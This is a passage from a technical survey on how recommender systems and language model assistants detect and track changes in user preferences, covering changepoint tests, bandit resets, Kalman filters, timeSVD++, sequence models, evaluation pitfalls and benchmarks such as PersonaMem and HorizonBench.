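GLR(n) = max over s of [s·KL(m₁, m) + (n − s)·KL(m₂, m)].

Here m₁ is the acceptance rate in the first s responses, m₂ is the rate in the rest, and m is the overall rate. The function KL(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how badly a rate of y describes data with a rate of x. The statistic is large when two separate rates fit the responses much better than one.

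*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Piecewise-Stationary Cascading Bandits* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compares three detectors on simulated responses whose rate jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 after 2,000 observations. Over 100 runs, the GLRT took about 25 observations on average to detect the jump, CUSUM about 30 and a window test about 46. CUSUM has three settings to tune and the window test has two, while the GLRT has only one, the tolerated false-alarm rate.

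The 2,000 earlier observations help a great deal because they determine the old rate almost exactly. A CUSUM given both rates and held to the same false-alarm standard would take about 20 observations to detect the change, so having to estimate the rates delays the GLRT only slightly. One person's record of 48 choices between short and detailed answers is much shorter, and its GLR statistic is about 3.6. For a record of that length, one term alone in the threshold that Wang, Zhou and colleagues use in their proofs is 9.5, so this test would not come near an alarm.

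Averages can also mislead when the situation varies. A user who gets harder questions this week may accept fewer answers without any change in taste. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual-Bandit Based Personalized Recommendation with Time-Varying User Interests*, account for this with a system that fits a model to the feedback from before the recent window, uses it to predict the response to each situation inside the window, and raises an alarm if the average error exceeds a threshold.

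The test averages the errors before taking their size, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a user begins to want longer answers at a desk and shorter ones on the phone, the model will predict too short a length at the desk and too long a length on the phone, and the average error may stay near zero.

### A probability for every possible change point

CUSUM and window tests both give a yes-or-no answer. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that instead keeps a probability for each possible run length, which is the time since the last change. With each new response, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero.

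The method needs a hazard function H(r), which *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) explains as how likely a change is at run length r. The simplest choice is a constant, such as one change per 100 responses. This is the same assumption that justifies exponential decay of old feedback. Each update then has four steps:

1. For each possible run length, the system predicts the next response using only the feedback since that run began.
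2. When the response arrives, the system multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that it gave to this response.
3. It moves a share H of each result to a run length of zero and lets the remaining 1 − H grow by one.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose there are two candidate explanations for the recipe user's responses. One is that the user has not changed and will reject 20% of the time. The other is that a new run began recently, and the few responses since then suggest a rejection rate of 60%. A rejection triples the odds in favour of the new run, and an acceptance halves them. The CUSUM example uses the same factors, adding their logarithms to the score. CUSUM keeps only the most favourable starting point, whereas the Bayesian method assigns probability to all of them.

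*Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes how Bayesian online changepoint detection averages the predictions of all possible run lengths (the time since the last change), weighted by their probabilities. The method can therefore predict without first deciding whether a change has happened. If a user rejected three suggestions in a row, a recipe assistant using this method would shift part of the way towards the new estimate of their preferences, and it would shift back if they returned to their usual choices.

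The answer still depends on the hazard. For the user with 48 choices, suppose that every rate of choosing short answers is equally likely before seeing any data. The observed choices are about 13 times as probable if the rate changed just before the last eight as if it never changed. With one change expected per 100 choices, the odds of a change at that exact point are about 1 to 8. With one expected per 20 choices, they are about 2 to 3. Including neighbouring change points raises the total probability of a change, but eight choices are not enough to tell whether the preference changed without an assumption about how often people change, and there is little evidence on that.

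Each response adds another possible run length, so memory use grows with the record. Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, repeat Adams and MacKay's remedy of dropping run lengths whose probability has become very small. A more serious limitation for preferences is that Adams and MacKay treat the values before and after a change as independent, so when a user returns to an old interest, the system has to learn it again.

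### What to do after an alarm

The most direct response to a detected change is a reset, which discards the old estimate and starts again. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) combines resets with a bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and gets feedback only on those it chose. The learner favours options whose estimated reward is high or uncertain. When CUSUM or a related test signals a change, the learner restarts those estimates.

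Wang, Zhou and colleagues use the GLRT in the same way for a learner that shows a list of three items chosen from ten. In a simulation with 25,000 steps and nine sudden changes, the learner's regret, or lost reward, was 528. A learner with a sliding window lost 665, one that ignored the changes lost 1,070, and one that discounted old feedback lost 1,180. A learner told the exact change points lost 472, so the detector achieved most of the possible gain. These conditions suit a detector because each stable period lasted 2,500 steps and each change was large.

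Resetting after an alarm wastes the evidence that caused it, so Xu and colleagues use that evidence for a warm start. For each item, their system keeps one model of the feedback before the recent window, one of the feedback in the window, and one of all feedback since the last change. It uses the third model to choose what to show. After an alarm, the window's model replaces the other two. Otherwise, the window moves forward by one response and the older feedback stays in use.

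The system also tests each item separately. Xu and colleagues give the example of a child who likes toys, grows into an adult who prefers sports products, and likes both for a few years in between. Because the tests are separate, an alarm about toys does not change the estimate for sports products. In an extended version, some preferences are common to all items and carry over after an alarm, which suits users like the moviegoer who still cares about storytelling.

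On ten days of news clicks from Yahoo, adding change detection raised the click rate by 2.7% for the basic version of the learner and 1.3% for the extended one. On listening data from the music service Last.fm, the gains were 2% and 2.4%. The gains are modest, and the Yahoo figures describe many readers' reactions to each article rather than changes in any one reader.

The detector raises an alarm when recent feedback looks extreme, so a warm start from that feedback tends to exaggerate the change. In the worked CUSUM example, the user accepted two of the eight recipes before the alarm. A model built from those eight would estimate an acceptance rate of 25%, although the true new rate was 40%. Xu and colleagues prove their theoretical guarantee for a modified algorithm that does not reuse the window and that restarts every item after any alarm, so the guarantee does not cover the version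 they tested.

Other users can supply the data that one person lacks. Li, Wu and Wang (2021), in *When and Whom to Collaborate with in a Changing Environment*, present CoDBand, which keeps a pool of preference models that all users share. Its detector counts a response as a surprise if it differs from the prediction by more than the model's uncertainty and ordinary noise allow. It raises an alarm when the share of surprises in the last τ interactions exceeds

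δ₁ + √(ln(1/δ₂)/(2τ)),

where δ₁ is the share of surprises to expect without a change and δ₂ controls false alarms. With both at 0.05 and τ = 20, it takes seven surprises in 20 interactions.

After an alarm, CoDBand sets aside the user's recent record and draws a model from the pool, where popular models are more likely to be picked. As new responses arrive, it multiplies each model's popularity by how well the model predicts them. Suppose 60 users have one model and 10 have another. If the second model gives each of the user's next three choices a probability of 0.7 and the first gives each 0.3, the second becomes about twice as likely as the first. CoDBand can also create a new model when none in the pool fits. The user doesn't have to teach the system everything again, though someone with unusual tastes will probably get a few popular recommendations first.

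The benefit depends on how much users have in common. Li, Wu and Wang simulated 100 users whose preferences changed at different times. When the users switched among ten kinds of preference, CoDBand's regret was 1,193, compared with 3,030 for a method that detected changes and rebuilt each user's model separately. With 100 kinds, the figures were 2,688 and 3,388, so CoDBand's reduction in regret fell from 61% to 21%. A learner given the change points and the groups had a regret of only 124 with ten kinds, which suggests that detecting changes and choosing models accounted for most of CoDBand's regret.

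The same experiments show that false alarms hurt performance. One competing method, which uses a cumulative sum test, often reported changes in a simulation where no preference changed. Each false report made it discard good data, and its losses grew quickly. On Yahoo news clicks, it did well at first and then got worse for the same reason. On the same data, a simple learner without change detection beat some of the more complicated methods.

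The evidence that CoDBand can track changes in real people's preferences is weaker. Individual records from Last.fm and the bookmarking site Delicious were too short to show preference changes, so Li, Wu and Wang grouped users by their social connections, split the groups into parts and joined the parts in random order. A "change" in this data is a switch from one group's preferences to another's, which is probably larger than most changes in one person's preferences. For MovieLens film ratings, they used real users with at least 3,000 observations each. Methods that pooled data across these users but assumed fixed preferences clearly beat methods that detected changes for each user separately, so more data helped more than faster adaptation.

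### Why detection needs exploration

A detector can only test feedback that the system has collected. If an assistant always gives detailed answers because it estimates that the user prefers them, the feedback may show when the user starts to dislike them, but it provides no evidence that the user has begun to like short answers, tables or diagrams. To collect that evidence, the assistant must sometimes offer something other than its estimated best choice.

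In the simulation by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, three poor items became very attractive at every other change and poor again at the next. Detection took about 119 steps on average for the improvements and 24 for the declines. This is probably because the learner was already showing the attractive items when they declined, but had rarely shown them before they improved.

Detection also takes longer when it depends on occasional exploration. If a system offers an alternative in one interaction out of ten and needs 12 responses to it, detection takes 120 interactions. Theoretical guarantees usually require a minimum amount of exploration. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reserve a fixed share of steps for showing every item in turn. Xu and colleagues include a similar rotation in the version of their method that they analyse, but not in the version they test.

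In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) examine what happens without enough exploration. Their system summarises product reviews for individual shoppers. It estimates how much a shopper cares about each of ten aspects of a product and picks review sentences that match. The shopper scores each summary, and when a score is above that shopper's usual level, the system raises the weight of the aspects in that summary. The system has no change detector. One version always picks the best-matching sentences, and another adds random noise to the choice.

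In a simulation, a shopper's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. Both versions lagged behind, but the version with random choices gradually recovered, while the other recovered only weakly. Roy and colleagues attribute the weak recovery to lock-in. If no sentence about the new interest appears in a summary, no score can raise its weight, and the system keeps choosing sentences about the old one.

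Random choice did little harm when preferences were stable. On a scale where 0 is what evenly spread evidence would achieve, the version with random choices scored 0.398 and a nearly deterministic one scored 0.400. But the drift result may depend partly on its setting. In further tests with ten aspects, the number used in the drift simulation, learning from feedback barely improved the fixed-choice version's results but improved the random version's by 0.30. With 15 aspects, the fixed-choice version gained 0.19 and the random one 0.18. The harm from always choosing the apparent best therefore seems to vary a lot with the design.

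Roy and colleagues also reduce the random noise and the speed of learning as interactions accumulate. This makes sense for a fixed preference, which the system knows better over time, but it makes a change in preference harder to follow the longer someone has used the system. A detector could restore both the noise and the speed of learning after an alarm, though it would still need some exploration to raise the alarm.

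### Change detection in an assistant's memory

Language model assistants can run similar tests on the style of a conversation. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) presents PAMU, which adds to an assistant's existing memory. After each turn, PAMU estimates five features: tone, emotion, response length, density of information and formality. For each feature, it keeps a sliding average of the last few turns and an exponential average that reaches further back. It blends the two into an estimate of the user's preference and adds a description, such as "brief" or "humorous", to the assistant's prompt.

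The detection score for a feature is the gap between the two averages,

C_t = |SW_t − EMA_t|,

where SW is the sliding average and EMA the exponential one. When C_t exceeds a threshold, PAMU treats the preference as changed and relies on the sliding average.

This is a window test in which the two windows overlap. Suppose the sliding average covers five turns and the exponential average keeps 90% of its old value at each turn. If a feature jumps by 1, the gap grows to 0.59 after five turns, then shrinks as the slower average catches up. If the feature drifts by 0.01 per turn, the gap never rises above about 0.07. The score is therefore suited to detecting sudden changes but barely responds to slow ones.

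A gap of a given size can also mean different things for different users. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025) had divided the gap by an estimate of its noise in their first version:

C_t = |SW_t − EMA_t| / (ε + √(Var(SW) + Var(EMA))),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This asks more of a user whose style varies from turn to turn. The two averages share much of their data, so the formula overstates the noise in their difference, but this only makes the detector more cautious. The published version drops the division and applies the same kind of threshold to erratic and steady users.

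Another problem is that PAMU measures response length and information density from the assistant's own replies. If the prompt asks for brief answers, the replies become brief, and the next measurement records a preference for brevity. If a user wants more detail but never says so, the estimate could stay unchanged indefinitely, which is a form of lock-in. Measuring the assistant's replies can also make a change in its behaviour look like a change in the user's taste.

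Sun and colleagues tested PAMU mainly on LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations with questions about their content. They added PAMU to four existing memory systems and scored the answers by word overlap with reference answers, using F1 and BLEU-1. On questions about time, the strongest memory system's F1 rose from 17.6 to 23.2 with a small language model from 2023. On questions answerable from a single session, its F1 with another small model rose only from 17.2 to 17.9, while BLEU-1 rose from 11.4 to 15.7.

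The F1 and BLEU-1 scores do not measure change detection. The questions are about what happened in a conversation or when, and neither score depends on whether or how soon the system detected a change in preference, or on how many false alarms it raised. Prompting for a brief, plain answer can increase word overlap with a short reference answer even if the user's preferences never changed. Sun and colleagues take the gains on questions about time as proof that PAMU can detect shifts in preference, but recalling the date of an event is a different task.

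Their test without the detector does not settle the question either, because removing the detector also stopped the prompt from adapting at all. The strongest system's average score on questions about time fell from 22.4 to 16.2, below the 19.5 it achieved with a fixed preference taken from the first five turns. The published pseudocode adds to the uncertainty because it updates the prompt on every turn and contains no detection step.

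Only one experiment measures detection directly. GPT-4 scored detection at 97% with PAMU and 48% without it, and ten human judges scored it at 95% and 45%. All four scores come from one five-turn dialogue that Sun and colleagues wrote for the experiment. In the third turn, the user announces a serious task and asks for more detail, so a model that simply followed the latest request would also adapt.

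Even in this dialogue, an immediate alarm would have to be very sensitive. PAMU's readings for length in the first three turns are 0.18, 0.16 and 0.45. With a sliding average over three turns and an exponential average that starts at the first reading and keeps 90% of its previous value at each turn, the two averages differ by only 0.06 at the third turn. For information density and formality, they differ by between 0.08 and 0.09. A threshold low enough to catch these gaps would probably respond to many ordinary differences between one message and the next. To find out how many, researchers would need to test long conversations, some with known change points and some with no change, and report both the detection delay and the number of false alarms.

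## Modelling a user's preferences as a function of time

Discounting and change detection both determine how much old evidence a system keeps. A system can instead model how the preference has changed over time, treating each observation as evidence about the preference on the day the user gave it. A film rating from 2003 is then still good evidence about the user's taste in 2003, and the model uses it to estimate their taste today. As with the time-dependent Bradley-Terry model, the result depends on the model's assumptions about how preferences can change.

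### Stable, gradual and day-specific terms

Many of these models extend matrix factorisation, which gives each user u a list of numbers p_u (a taste vector) and each item i a list q_i of the same length. It predicts u's rating of i by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products, written q_i·p_u, and it fits both lists to existing ratings.

Koren's timeSVD++, published in 2009, lets parts of this prediction depend on the date. The predicted rating of film i by user u on day t is

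r(u, i, t) = μ + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i·(p_u(t) + z_u).

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_i(t) is the film's popularity in the ten-week period around day t, and b_u(t) is how generously the user rates. The term z_u adjusts the taste vector according to which films the user chose to rate. The user's generosity has a stable part, a gradual deviation and a day-specific term:

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u·dev_u(t) + b_u,t, where dev_u(t) = sign(t − t_u)·|t − t_u|^0.4.

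The date t_u is the average date of the user's ratings, and α_u sets the direction and size of the gradual change. The last term, b_u,t, has a separate value for each day the user rated something. Each number in the taste vector p_u(t) has the same three parts.

The power of 0.4, which Koren chose by cross-validation, makes the gradual change level off. The deviation is 6.3 at 100 days from the average date and only 8.3 at 200 days. The modelled change is therefore always fastest near the middle of the user's record. The curve fits a real switch at that point fairly well, but not a switch near the end.

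Koren tested the model on more than 100 million Netflix ratings from about 480,000 customers, using the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical size of a prediction error, in stars. The table gives results for simpler models without the taste vectors.

| Terms in the model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Fixed film popularity and fixed user generosity | 0.9799 |
| Film popularity varies by period | 0.9771 |
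| User generosity also changes gradually | 0.9731 |
| User generosity also has a day-specific term | 0.9605 |

The day-specific term accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement. With taste vectors of 200 numbers, the RMSE was 0.9009 for plain matrix factorisation, 0.8911 for a version that added z_u, and 0.8799 for timeSVD++. With only ten numbers per vector, timeSVD++ scored 0.8971, still better than plain matrix factorisation with 200. Netflix's own system scored 0.9514, and the team that won the company's prize took almost three years to reach 0.8554.

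Some of this gain has little to do with taste. A change in b_u(t) shifts all of a user's predicted ratings by the same amount, so it makes the predictions more accurate without changing the order of the recommendations. Ratings can also shift across a whole service, as in early 2004, when the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren suggests that Netflix may have become better at matching people with films, or may have changed the labels attached to the stars.

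The day-specific term can be fitted only to days on which the user has already rated something, so it helps explain past ratings but cannot predict future ones. Koren sets it to zero for future days and explains that it is useful for cleaning the old data. Suppose a user gives 20 films an average of 3 stars, and then gives ten films an average of 4 on one cheerful evening. A model without day-specific terms would predict about the overall average, 3.3, for next month. With such a term, the model can attribute most of the extra star to that evening and keep its long-term estimate close to 3. If the cheerful evening was the start of a lasting change, the model will predict too low until ratings from other days shift its stable and gradual parts.

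The Netflix results may overstate the benefit of this cleaning. Koren notes that many test ratings fell on days when the user had no other rating. The remaining test ratings fell on the same day as training ratings, so the model could reuse the term it had fitted for that day. The published errors average over both groups. Besides mood, the term may reflect a different member of the household rating films that day.

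Koren applied the same approach to a method that predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar films. Each past rating loses influence on the prediction as it ages, at a rate the model learns for each user. Training still counts errors on old and new ratings equally, because old ratings remain useful for learning which films are similar. Adding this decay reduced the RMSE from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

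### The Kalman filter

While timeSVD++ fits a curve to a finished record, a Kalman filter updates its estimate after every signal. It also keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is. In its simplest form, the preference is a single number x that takes a random step each day, and each signal y equals the current preference plus noise:

x_t = x_(t−1) + w_t, y_t = x_t + v_t.

The steps w_t have variance q and the noise v_t has variance r. Suppose that after the latest signal the estimate is m and its variance is P. If the next signal comes Δ days later, the best guess before seeing it is still m, because the steps are as likely to go up as down. The uncertainty has grown, however, to

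P⁻ = P + qΔ.

When the signal y arrives, the filter takes a weighted average, (1 − K)m + Ky. The variance of this average is (1 − K)²P⁻ + K²r, which is smallest when

K = P⁻/(P⁻ + r).

K is called the gain. The new estimate is m + K(y − m), and its variance is (1 − K)P⁻.

If the user gives one signal a day, the gain settles at a constant value. Each signal then removes exactly as much variance as a day of drift adds, so KP⁻ = q. Substituting the formula for K gives (P⁻)² = q(P⁻ + r), and therefore

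P⁻ = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

With r = 1 and q = 0.01, P⁻ is 0.105, and the gain and the variance after each update are both 0.095. If the user gives no feedback for 30 days, the variance rises to 0.095 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.395, and the gain for the next signal is 0.395/1.395, or about 0.28. That signal counts three times as much as one that arrives after one day.

With daily feedback, this filter is the same as exponential discounting with γ = 1 − 0.095 = 0.905, but the two methods differ after a break in feedback.

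| Method | Weight of a new signal with daily feedback | Weight of a new signal after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 9.5% | 28% |
| Fixed discount per signal | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Fixed discount per day | 9.5% | 66% |

Discounting old evidence once per signal makes no allowance for the break, while discounting it once per day allows too much. The daily discount cuts the weight of all earlier evidence to a twentieth, as if the variance of the old estimate had risen to 1.9 instead of 0.4. The Kalman filter also adapts to new users. If it starts with a variance of 1, the first three daily signals have gains of 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, so the estimate moves quickly at first and then steadies. Choices between two options are noisier than the signals in this example. With a noise variance of r = 4, the gain is about 0.05 with daily feedback and 0.11 after 30 days without feedback.

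The gain depends on when signals arrive and on the assumed values of q and r, but not on the signals themselves. A surprising signal therefore doesn't make the filter adapt faster. If the preference jumps, the estimate takes seven daily signals to cover half the distance and about 23 to cover 90% of it.

Gultekin and Paisley (2015) combined the Kalman filter with matrix factorisation in *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes*. Each user and each film has a vector that drifts at random, and its uncertainty grows with the time since the last rating. They compared this model with the same model without drift, and each model predicted every rating before learning from it. With vectors of 30 numbers, drift reduced the RMSE from 0.8668 to 0.8540 (1.5%) on Netflix and from 0.7786 to 0.7635 (1.9%) on MovieLens.

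The comparison is a fair test of drift in general but not of drift in users' taste, because the films' vectors could move too. It also counts only predictions where the user and the film each had at least 200 earlier ratings, although the average Netflix customer rated 208 films in total. In most cases, Gultekin and Paisley saw no clear change in a user's film preferences, and they argue that few people fundamentally change their taste. For the film data, the model learned one drift rate for all users, so it assumed the same amount of movement for everyone, including the few whose taste changed. The method allows individual rates that vary over time, but they used these only for share prices.

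A filter can also work with written descriptions instead of numbers. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps several weighted hypotheses about what a user currently wants, such as concise implementation details or broader conceptual explanations. When the user picks a response, a language model scores the candidate responses under each hypothesis. The system then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that best fit the choice, much as CoDBand does with its pool of preference models. *HyperTrace* can therefore keep competing explanations that the simple Kalman filter would average into one estimate. The weights are only as reliable as the language model's predictions of what a person fitting each description would choose.

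### Learning the direction of change

A random walk has no direction, so its forecast for next month is the same as its estimate for today. Some preferences follow a more predictable course. Sun, Varshney and Subbian (2011), in *Dynamic Matrix Factorization*, give the example of a customer who buys products for toddlers and later for adolescents. Their model multiplies each user's taste vector by a transition matrix A at every step and then adds random noise:

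p_u(t) = A·p_u(t−1) + noise.

The matrix A can represent how interest in one kind of product leads to interest in another. The model learns A by alternating between estimating every user's path and finding the A that best fits all the paths. It also runs a smoother, a backward pass that uses later observations to correct the estimates for earlier dates.

In a simulation with 500 users, 500 items and 20 time steps, the model tracked the users' preferences well from 0.5% of the possible ratings. An earlier version of Koren's model usually did worse than matrix factorisation without dates, because it fitted straight lines to curved paths. However, the simulated preferences followed the same kind of equation as the model, and the smoother could use later ratings to estimate earlier preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reconstruct such paths, but not that real people's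 preferences follow them or that the method can forecast the next time step.

All users share one matrix in this model, so everyone's taste must develop by the same rule. Lo, Liao and Chang (2015), in *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences*, instead learn a separate rule for each user:

p_u(t) = A_u·p_u(t−1) + c_u,

where c_u is a constant change per step. They divided each dataset into ten periods, tested on the last one, and estimated the user's taste vector in five overlapping windows before it. On simulated users, this reduced the RMSE by between 7% and 27% compared with ordinary matrix factorisation. The reduction on real ratings was 5.04% for the shopping site Ciao, 0.87% for Epinions, 0.78% for Flixster and 0.24% for MovieLens. The largest gain comes from the smallest test, with only 826 ratings.

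Each user's rule is estimated from very little data. With 30 numbers in the taste vector, A_u and c_u contain 930 parameters, all learned from only four changes between windows. Lo and colleagues use a penalty that sets most entries of the matrix to their default values, which keeps the fit stable but leaves little in the rule that is specific to the user.

They report that most of the gain comes from users whose taste vectors were moving at the time of prediction, and give one Ciao user as an example. This user's vector stays the same for four windows and changes in the fifth. The method moves a vector only when the user has rated something in that window, so this user's training ratings probably all came from the last window before the test. In that case, there was no earlier preference for the user to drift from. The forecast adds the average change over the four steps, which is a quarter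 of the one observed change. This raises all five of the user's predicted ratings by about 20%, which brings them closer to the true ratings but leaves their order the same. The model seems to have learned that this person gives high ratings, which is useful but is not a change in taste.

In *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts*, Zafari, Moser and Baarslag (2018) use separate components to model a user's rating habits, how much a feature such as genre matters to the user, and which genre the user prefers. They found that which components drift varies considerably between datasets, so a model that works for films may not suit another domain.

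### Reading the history in order

Sequence models treat a user's history as a series of events and learn from many users which event is likely to come next, so they don't need an explicit equation for how a preference changes. Most of the recent ones use the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weight each past event for the current prediction. Attention alone ignores order, so developers also give the model each event's position in the history.

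An event's position in a sequence is an imperfect substitute for its time. *Rotate Both Ways* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who puts a jacket in the basket, is inactive for three weeks and then buys electronics. A model given only the order of events treats these two as adjacent and gives the jacket too much weight. Time alone is not enough either. A user who played a building game an hour ago may well want to continue it, but this is less likely if they have played several shooting games since.

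Wei and colleagues therefore use both position and date. Their model represents each event as a list of numbers and rotates pairs of these numbers before comparing events. The angle of rotation depends on the event's position for some pairs and on its date for others. A date-based pair's contribution to the match between two events varies with cos(ωΔt), where Δt is the time between them and ω differs from pair to pair. At ω = 2π/7 per day, for example, the cosine is at its maximum when events are a whole number of weeks apart, which helps the model to recognise weekly habits.

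*Decoupled Temporal Encoding for Generative Recommendation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related model for food delivery and local shopping on the Taobao app. The model gives each event a time signal that combines the event's age, the hour, the day of the week and recent surges in traffic to the shop, and it adjusts the mix for each user. It uses the order of events mainly when they are close together in time.

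| Data | Longest history, in events | Measure | Order only | Order and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online games (Wei and colleagues) | 1,024 | Next item is in the top ten | 55.4% | 55.8% |
| MovieLens films (Wei and colleagues) | 50 | Next item is in the top ten | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Taobao food and shopping (Jia and colleagues) | 150 | Clicked item ranks above an unclicked one | 68.9% | 71.0% |
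| KuaiRand short videos (Jia and colleagues) | 150 | Clicked item ranks above an unclicked one | 90.0% | 92.4% |

The gains are consistent but small. The MovieLens gain also depends on how the model divides its capacity between order and time. When only a tenth of the pairs used dates, the model did slightly worse than with order alone. The Taobao gain comes partly from information about shop traffic, which an order-only model lacks. Without that information, the model scored 70.2%, still 1.3 points above order alone.

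Information about time can improve predictions even when a user's preferences don't change. In the Taobao data, removing the daily and weekly rhythms lowered the score by 1.2 points, slightly more than the 1.1 points lost by removing the age of events. Someone who orders lunch on weekdays and groceries at weekends may have had the same preferences for years. The daily signal is also crude, because it is a single sine wave with the same value at noon and at midnight. Koren looked for such rhythms in the Netflix ratings and found none that improved predictions, perhaps because people can rate a film at any time of day.

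In a three-week live test, the Taobao model increased the click rate by 1.8%. The system it replaced already used time, so this result shows the benefit of representing time better, not of adding time to a model that uses only the order of a user's actions.

For repeat purchases, the length of the gap matters more. *Time-Interval-Aware Disentangled Expert Modeling for Next-Basket Recommendation* (2026) predicts what a shopper will buy on the next trip and lets each product's influence fade at its own rate. The model did better with real time gaps than with order alone, especially on sparse datasets. An order-based version remained competitive for groceries, which people buy at regular intervals. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, found smaller gains for users with sparse histories, so the benefit seems to depend on whether the time since the last event helps predict the next one. *SS4Rec* (2025)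 brings sequence models closer to the Kalman filter by using a hidden state that evolves in continuous time.

None of the four tests in the table covers a very long history. According to *GEMs* (2026), users of large services often accumulate more than 100,000 interactions, about 100 times the longest history in the table. Public data offers little help, since *GEMs* reports an average history of about eight events in a widely used set of Amazon reviews and around 500 in one from Taobao. The tests therefore show what dates add when a model uses recent behaviour, but not how well it can use them to interpret preferences from many years ago.

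### Testing a tracker on old data

Developers usually test these models offline by hiding part of an old log, training on the rest and comparing the predictions with the hidden events. If preferences change, the hidden events must come after the training data, as they would in real use. *LONGER* (2025), a model for advertising on the video app Douyin, trains on 123 days of logs and predicts the next seven. Gultekin and Paisley predict each event before learning from it, which tests the tracker throughout the record instead of only at the end.

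A random split leaks information from the future into the training data. For the user who made 40 choices between detailed and short answers and then eight more after a change, hiding a random quarter of the choices leaves, on average, six of the eight later ones in the training data. The model can then use the user's 45th choice to predict the 41st, although a deployed system would have had no evidence of the change at that point. The split also makes day-specific terms look predictive, because ratings from the same evening end up in both the training data and the test data.

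Leave-one-out, a common design that hides each user's last event, prevents a model from training on that user's later events but not on other users' later events. Wei and colleagues use it on MovieLens, whose ratings span two decades. A model may therefore train on what people watched in 2014 and then predict the last rating of someone who left in 1998, using patterns that nobody could have known at the time. For their own gaming data, they avoid this by holding out the last day for everyone.

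Even a clean split can favour the wrong tracker if the developer looks only at the average score. Suppose 5% of users change their preferences at the start of a test with 100 predictions per user. A slow tracker is right 80% of the time for stable users, but only 40% of the time during the first 40 predictions after a change. A fast tracker is right 79% of the time for stable users and needs only ten predictions to recover. The slow tracker has the higher average, 79.2% against 78.8%, although it gives each user whose preferences change 30 more interactions of poor service.

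The choice of users also affects the average. In an ordinary log, people who give a lot of feedback dominate the score. Netflix reduced this problem with a hold-out set that contained a larger share of ratings from people who rarely rate. Koren considers this closer to what a recommender needs to do in practice. But the set did not give extra weight to users whose taste had changed, so it did not measure recovery.

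To measure recovery, developers can line up users by the moment their preferences changed and plot accuracy against the number of interactions since then. This requires known change points, so the data has to come from simulated users or from people who report their changes as they happen. In the example above, the plot would show one tracker recovering after 10 interactions and the other after 40, even though the averages favour the slower tracker by 0.4 percentage points.

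## Whether language models notice a changed preference in conversation

A language model that reads a user's past conversations can learn about a changed preference from what the user says as well as from what they choose. Users sometimes state the change, but often they only mention an event, such as a new job or an injury, and the model has to work out what it means for their preferences. Researchers test this mostly on simulated users, whose preference changes they know.

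### Stated and implied changes

An explicit update is a direct statement that something about the user has changed, such as "I prefer Mediterranean cuisine now." Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, study changes that the user never states, which they call implicit conflicts. An earlier message supports a belief about some attribute of the user, and a later message implies that the belief no longer holds, although nobody has said so outright. In their notation,

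m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a),

which means that the new message m_n, combined with ordinary world knowledge K, rules out the old value v_o of attribute a.

Some implicit conflicts concern a single attribute. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. Both messages are about where the user lives, but the user never says they have left Seattle.

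Other conflicts arise when a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later says they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message is about the user's health, but it also means they can't cycle to work for now. Neither message mentions this link, so the model has to infer it.

The user with the broken leg may like cycling as much as ever. An assistant should stop suggesting it for a while, but has no reason to conclude that the user's taste has changed. STALE covers many such circumstances, and only 14 of the 104 attributes behind its scenarios fall under preferences and values. Its results therefore concern outdated beliefs about users in general, not just their preferences.

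### When the user states the change

Language models make errors even when users say explicitly that their preferences have changed. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark with 20 simulated people, up to 60 conversations per history and about 6,000 questions. In one example, a fan of Italian food discovers a gluten allergy and tells the chatbot they are switching to other dishes. Each question offers four responses, and the wrong ones are outdated or irrelevant.

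The best models then available chose the right response about half the time. They scored 60–70% when recalling a fact or tracing how a preference had changed, but only 30–50% when fitting a response to the user's latest situation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that tracing a preference's history is easier because it leads the model to go through the changes one by one.

A model can also give an outdated answer because the user mentions an old preference again. In one dialogue from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user first prefers to learn visually, then switches to reading, and later remarks that the visual style is "no longer current". Asked for the latest preference, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answers "visual". Moving such a remark closer to the question, without changing its wording, raised Qwen's share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers with the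 remark in either position, so stronger models may avoid this error.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that in tasks such as coding and database work, models could still act on a change that the user had proposed and then rejected. Models also continued to follow requirements that the user had replaced. Chen and colleagues conclude that models confuse what someone has mentioned with what is currently in effect.

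### How HorizonBench tests implied changes

HorizonBench tests whether models notice preference changes that follow from life events. It has 360 simulated users, each with about six months of dialogue. The average history contains about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a 400-page book.

When a life event changes a simulated user's preferences, a language model writes the event and the new preferences together. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences, but may express them in later conversations.

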